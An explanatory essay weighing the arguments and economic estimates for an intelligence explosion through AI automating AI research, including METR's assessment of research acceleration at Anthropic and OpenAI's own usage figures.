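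In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) assumes that the effort to improve the machine is partly human and partly the machine's own, and that the machine's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth approaches a linear rate.

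Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls. He supposes that before a machine can contribute much to its own design, its ability doubles every 18 months with constant human effort, roughly as computers have improved. The same effort then produces twice as much improvement after each doubling, so recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*. Once the machine's effort, proportional to *I*, dominates, the formula gives a rate of improvement proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth. If the machine starts out contributing as much as its human designers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024) quotes these figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how strong the assumption is.

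Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself. Most technology is far from that point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making web searches 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their working hours, and the next improvement comes barely sooner. An AI that writes code contributes much more to its own improvement, because writing code is a large part of AI research.

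Bostrom also expects AI to attract more money and talent as it nears the human level. It probably would, but more funding does not reliably speed up a technology. The guide compared government spending on renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, with measures of progress in the field and found surprisingly little relationship.

Some of Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are out of date. One was that a new human-level AI could quickly become much better by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide asked why such an AI wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models have already been trained on most of it, so the same text can't provide another sudden leap.

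### One scale or many

Bostrom, Chalmers and Good all treat intelligence as a single quantity that can go up. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, relative to what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. On this view, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games could be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after fifty. AI could gain abilities for years from more data and chips without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

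Chalmers avoids this problem by doing without the word "intelligence". He argues that an explosion needs only an ability that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, such as programming. Other abilities that people care about would then improve to the extent that they correlate with it. This version of the argument is easier to test but weaker, because programming ability might explode while scientific judgement or political skill barely improved, and the result would not be superintelligence. Chalmers thought the correlation would be strong enough to make an explosion interesting, but called its extent an open question.

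Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, there would be no obvious way to put numbers on them. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength. A player 400 points ahead has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of about 100 to 1. If a program gains 100 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold every four years, so it is equally correct to call its progress linear, measured in Elo, or exponential, measured in odds.

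Taking logarithms can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a number that grows to infinity also grows to infinity. The choice of scale matters more when an assumption about causes depends on it. Bostrom's *I*² requires the machine's research effort to be proportional to the same quantity that doubles every 18 months. If that quantity is close to raw computing power, and effort rises only with its logarithm, the formula gives *I* log *I* instead, and *I* no longer reaches infinity in finite time.

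Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in every 1,000, and then none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact that a change of coordinates could remove, unlike the singularity at the centre.

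Ord applies this distinction to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI was perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long the task. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and a different AI might do much harder tasks with less compute.

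### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Because this requires very fast growth for a long time, he argues that it is improbable from the outset, though not that it is impossible, and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

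Thorstad's best-documented reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Smarter researchers would still face this difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder. Even a mild decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

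But the chip industry is also good evidence for the other side. Each doubling came to need eighteen times as much research, yet chips kept doubling roughly every two years and became about three million times more capable over that period. Progress continued because companies kept hiring researchers. If AI can do the research, better AI and more chips add researchers, and research effort might grow faster than the difficulty. In the discussion under Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter pointed out that standard economic models can produce hyperbolic growth this way even when ideas get much harder to find. A defender of the paper answered that it had never called diminishing returns decisive. Both are right, and whether effort would outgrow difficulty has to be measured.

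Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. If a job takes ten hours and nine of them shrink to nothing, it still takes one hour, so the job is only ten times faster. AI research depends on many steps that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Another commenter replied that the inputs can partly replace one another. A laboratory short of data can use compute to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. This helps only where substitutes exist. Still, a tenfold speed-up is hardly a reassuring limit. Ord observes that it would bring a decade of progress every year without any change in the shape of the curve.

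Physical limits will eventually stop growth. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Benthall argues that rewriting software also has limits, because no program can draw a more accurate conclusion than its data allow or run faster than its hardware allows. Once a machine reaches those limits, it needs better hardware or new data from the outside world to improve further.

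None of this shows that the limits are close to the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum. A commenter on Harris's summary went further, arguing that people must be close to the least intelligent beings who could design something smarter than themselves, since their scientific ability is a by-product of skills like using tools and understanding one another. Speed and numbers could also make up for a lack of cleverness. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its algorithms were no better than a human brain's, the gap between it and a person would be at least as large as the gap between a person and a dog.

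Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess and Go results are much weaker evidence because they are measured in Elo, though that objection does not automatically apply to the weather forecasts. Thorstad also asked believers to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had offered a plausible one. The time horizon now shows such growth, but it covers too narrow a range of tasks to show that intelligence in general is growing exponentially.

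Thorstad is most convincing when he criticises other people's arguments. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and it cannot show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

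Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems become easier to improve, also fails because the effort put into improving chips was not constant. Thorstad adds that better data and more hardware could plausibly improve AI but give no reason to expect an explosion. He says Bostrom's suggestion of one last brilliant software insight only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

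### Where the dispute lies

The first two of Chalmers's premises are well supported. Human-level AI within centuries is now a cautious forecast, and machine learning already outperforms the best people in several fields. The dispute is about the amplification that is supposed to follow. Neither believers nor sceptics have shown whether the proportionality thesis holds for long enough or whether returns fall steeply enough to break it. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers, called the question "an open problem" in a long report about it.

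The amount of amplification needed depends on how capable the resulting AI has to be. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections get stronger as the required growth increases, and they are strong against the prospect of a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass mice. Superintelligence can also mean outdoing the best experts in practically every field, which requires much less growth. AI that already matches those experts at much of mathematics and programming might need only a few more generations to get there, so an intelligence explosion that ended early could still produce it. A failure of correlation could prevent this, if AI kept getting better at AI research but not at the work it now does badly.

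## When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

Economists have tried to measure the returns that Chalmers and Thorstad argued about. Most of them start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves a technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate a given team can achieve falls by about a quarter each time the technology doubles.

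With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones, like Kremer, relied on a growing population to supply more of them.

AI could supply them much faster. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord writes the supply of AI labour as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute that runs these researchers. Jones's equation then becomes

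d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Each time *A* doubles, the extra AI researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. On fixed compute, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so that *r* = λ/β is more than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

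Suppose the starting level and the constants all equal 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the solution is *A* = (1 − 0.2*t*)^−5, which becomes infinite at *t* = 5. With the values swapped, the solution is *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5, which keeps growing forever, but by a smaller percentage each year. The table also shows the borderline case, in which λ equals β and growth is exponential.

| Time | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) | λ = β (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (*r* = 0.67) |
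|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 18.9 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |
| 10 | no value | 22,026 | 243 |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, translate *r* into doubling times. They suppose that AI has taken over all AI research, that the first doubling of software takes a month and that no effort is duplicated. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, which they call a fizzle. AI capacity would still rise about thirtyfold in the first year of a fizzle, which by their very rough estimate is comparable to a year of progress in 2025 from better software and more hardware combined.

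Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, since it describes more and more copies of an AI that never gets cleverer. He regards it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson estimate 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

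Eth and Davidson first adjust these figures upwards. The estimates mostly measure the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard, so they leave out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether. Each omission might double *r*, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But compute was growing quickly in the years the estimates cover, and some of the improvement in algorithms may be due to that growth. With hardware held fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, and they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if AI fully automates AI research and nobody intervenes. The adjustments are largely guesswork, but they matter a great deal because most of the raw figures are close to 1.

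### Capability and efficiency

Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

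Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides AI research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability, written α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task in the model.

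The tasks depend on each other, so the ones people still do can delay the whole project. The size of the delay depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, it can't make up for the shortage at all. At any σ below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an existing model of automation.

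With *L* human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

*L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 50 per cent of the tasks, this ceiling is about 6 times what the people could produce alone. It is about 370 times at 90 per cent and about 130,000 times at 99 per cent. The ceiling rises steeply because people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and because abundant AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work. If σ were 0, automating 90 per cent of the tasks would allow only ten times the output, as in Thorstad's example of a ten-hour job in which nine of the hours are eliminated.

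Output can be far below the ceiling. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, and the laboratory's chips can run AI labour equivalent to another 900 researchers. The ceiling is about 37,000 researchers' worth of work, but the laboratory gets only 1,000, because that is all the human and AI labour it has. A more capable AI would not help, since the same chips would have to cover more tasks. The laboratory needs more efficient AI, so that the same chips can do the work of more researchers.

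An explosion on fixed compute therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. If only efficiency improves, the work that people still do becomes the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the supply of AI labour stays the same. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, and progress accelerates only if the lower return exceeds 1.

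The efficiency return is the same ratio as *r*, applied to the cost of running AI. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers the return from how working hours are spread over short and long tasks and from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. By this method, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that comes from extra training compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

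To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen and the data are too poor for a precise forecast. In 37 per cent of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in only 7 per cent.

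The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's baseline is a weighted average of four estimates. Used alone, three of them would each give a return between 1.07 and 1.36, while the fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, would give about 0.1.

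That last figure is probably too pessimistic. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and they might find other kinds of algorithms if the computers stopped growing. But the figure shows how much of the measured progress may have depended on more compute, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion.

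The capability estimate depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, which Tadepalli calculates from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. If very long tasks make up more of AI research than this sample suggests, lengthening the time horizon would automate less of the work than estimated.

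The model leaves out some possibilities that would make an explosion more likely. It assumes that AI never automates research completely, although some forecasters expect full automation within a few years. It also treats AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue only as more efficient at that task. The model also leaves out something that would make an explosion less likely, because it uses compute only to run AI researchers and not for their experiments.

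### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for chips, and as ideas got harder to find, they would need more experiments for each discovery. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to such an explosion, but argues against it.

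The strength of the objection again depends on σ, this time between compute and research labour. The table follows Forethought's calculation, which weights the two inputs equally. It shows how much faster than today software could improve with unlimited researchers and fixed compute.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
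| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The research group Epoch AI, which pressed the objection, cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, progress could become only five or six times as fast as today, and diminishing returns would then slow it down. Forethought finds any limit below ten times implausible and thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion later.

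Forethought is right to distrust the figures from manufacturing. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. In a small survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a laboratory became as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times as fast.

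Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could catch mistakes before using any compute, stop a run as soon as the answer was clear, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better programs for running agents, need little training.

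Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have shifted spending towards compute. Whitfill and Wu tested this on 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers can readily replace compute.

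They then repeated the analysis, assuming that laboratories need experiments nearly as large as their best models. Although chips have become cheaper to use, near-frontier experiments have become more expensive because the best models have grown so much. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced, and if they did, a fixed team of human researchers could start one too.

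The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate suggests that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, the results from both versions could be wrong, especially those from the second.

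Forethought has a good reply to the second version. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet algorithms have kept improving, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0. But a milder bottleneck could have gone unnoticed because the number of researchers was growing so quickly.

Compute could prevent an explosion even if it sets no hard limit. Suppose that σ is exactly 1, that compute stays fixed, and that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, roughly Epoch AI's estimate. AI labour then contributes only a third of the research effort, so by Whitfill and Wu's condition *r* has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Counting experimental compute as a research input also lowers the measured value of *r*, because compute has grown faster than staff. On Tadepalli's figures,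 it falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

But if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments in the same proportion as the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the threshold returns to 1. So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments will remain informative. When the best model is a thousand times more powerful than today's, an experiment that fits on today's chips may reveal little about how to improve it.

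Training each new model also takes time, which limits how quickly the feedback loop can repeat. Eth and Davidson expect AI companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If the first run took two months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models, so the acceleration would be weaker.

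### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback loop is at present. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

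One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It puts the return to research at about 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. It then uses the relationship between compute and the index to calculate that AI research would sustain its own acceleration only if each additional point increased research effort by at least 15 per cent.

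The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues have suggests a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain would fall short of the roughly tenfold gain the threshold implies over 16 points. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

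This conclusion is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. The estimates they list range from a 1.5-fold improvement each year, for the initial training of small models, to a tenfold improvement, for all software advances together. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent. The loop would already have passed that threshold if the staff's reports were accurate. But laboratories now use far more compute to run AI researchers than they did when the estimates were made. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

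Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's strength now, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's more favourable result is compatible with theirs because his conditions describe where the loop would end up if recent automation trends continued. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become self-sustaining as AI takes over more tasks.

AI research could also sustain its own acceleration only for a while. If training had two equally expensive steps and AI could improve just one, making that step free would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to be most useful where a program can quickly check the result, such as in making existing code run faster. They also think AI might accelerate at improving algorithms but not at work that depends on scarce data or hard-to-test judgement.

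All these calculations hold compute fixed, but a company whose AI improves can earn or raise more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can help sustain an acceleration when software improvements alone are too weak, and could even sustain one without any software improvements. AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, though investors still provide most of the money they spend. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because new chips take longer to make and install than new code.

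## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Any calculation about self-sustaining acceleration needs a figure for how much AI speeds up research now. For most of 2026, such figures came mainly from the AI companies and their staff. Then Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that devised the time horizon, examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

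### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October.

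The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

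The evidence for acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from released models alone could also fit a steady pace of progress with a single large jump, Claude Mythos. Anthropic's scores for its internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models.

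Ord's concern about the scale of chess ratings also applies here. A doubled slope means the rate of progress has doubled only if a point on the index represents the same improvement at the top as lower down. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so their scores increasingly depend on the few hard tests that remain. There is therefore much better evidence that progress has sped up than that its rate has doubled.

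METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are one candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to these models.

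Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore also cannot check METR's report that it found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration.

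METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. The finding would be much stronger if a second group with the same access confirmed it, though none of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong.

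### Anthropic's own risk reports

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models improve, uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

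Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report for August that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

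METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

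An earlier report, from February, had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people struggle to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research in important fields.

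### Shares, spending and code

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track such work. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

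To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. In February, it had led less than 1 per cent.

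That is a very large change in six months, even allowing for Claude rating itself. But the share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and AI made that part instantaneous while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, since supervising it takes time.

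OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

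These numbers measure how much AI the researchers use. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that daily spending per researcher was around $150 to $165 in early July and about $600 in August, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Research surely did not become four times as fast in those few weeks. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because work that AI cannot do will take up more of researchers' time.

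OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. This comes closer to measuring research, but the company's compute has grown a lot since then, so AI may not be the cause of the increase.

Counting lines of code has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day as before AI coding tools took hold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) estimated what the eightfold rise implied for researchers. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Even that may be too high, because AI might write twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and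 researchers might be producing programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, or that they write mainly for fun.

Epoch AI measured contributions to OpenAI's public Codex software by hours of work rather than lines of code. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By the models' estimates, 41 core contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work on 8 per cent of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

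Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI does not show how much value it adds. A May survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to draw fifty charts in an hour has done work that would otherwise take days, but if only two of the charts were worth drawing, the real gain is small.

People may also mean different things by the same number. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding interpretation, in which AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, whether in meetings, thinking or programming. It calls a gain of this kind very unlikely.

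### The time horizon and its longest tasks

The time horizon measures what a model can do by itself. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, then runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A horizon of 12 hours therefore refers to tasks difficult enough to take a skilled person 12 hours, and the AI may finish them much faster.

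The values in the table are METR's estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the first six, and Anthropic cites the last.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
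| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. It later added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers.

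The last row includes "at least" because METR is running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50 per cent point, it needs many tasks that the model fails. Tadepalli's analysis showed that only 15 tasks in the collection took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. One more success or failure changes the success rate on those 15 by nearly 7 percentage points. Companies have released stronger models since Mythos Preview, but these tasks are a poor measure of how much stronger they are.

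The time horizon also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Some AI research is like that, such as making an existing program run faster, but much of it is not, so a single time horizon cannot be converted into a speed of research.

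### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic.

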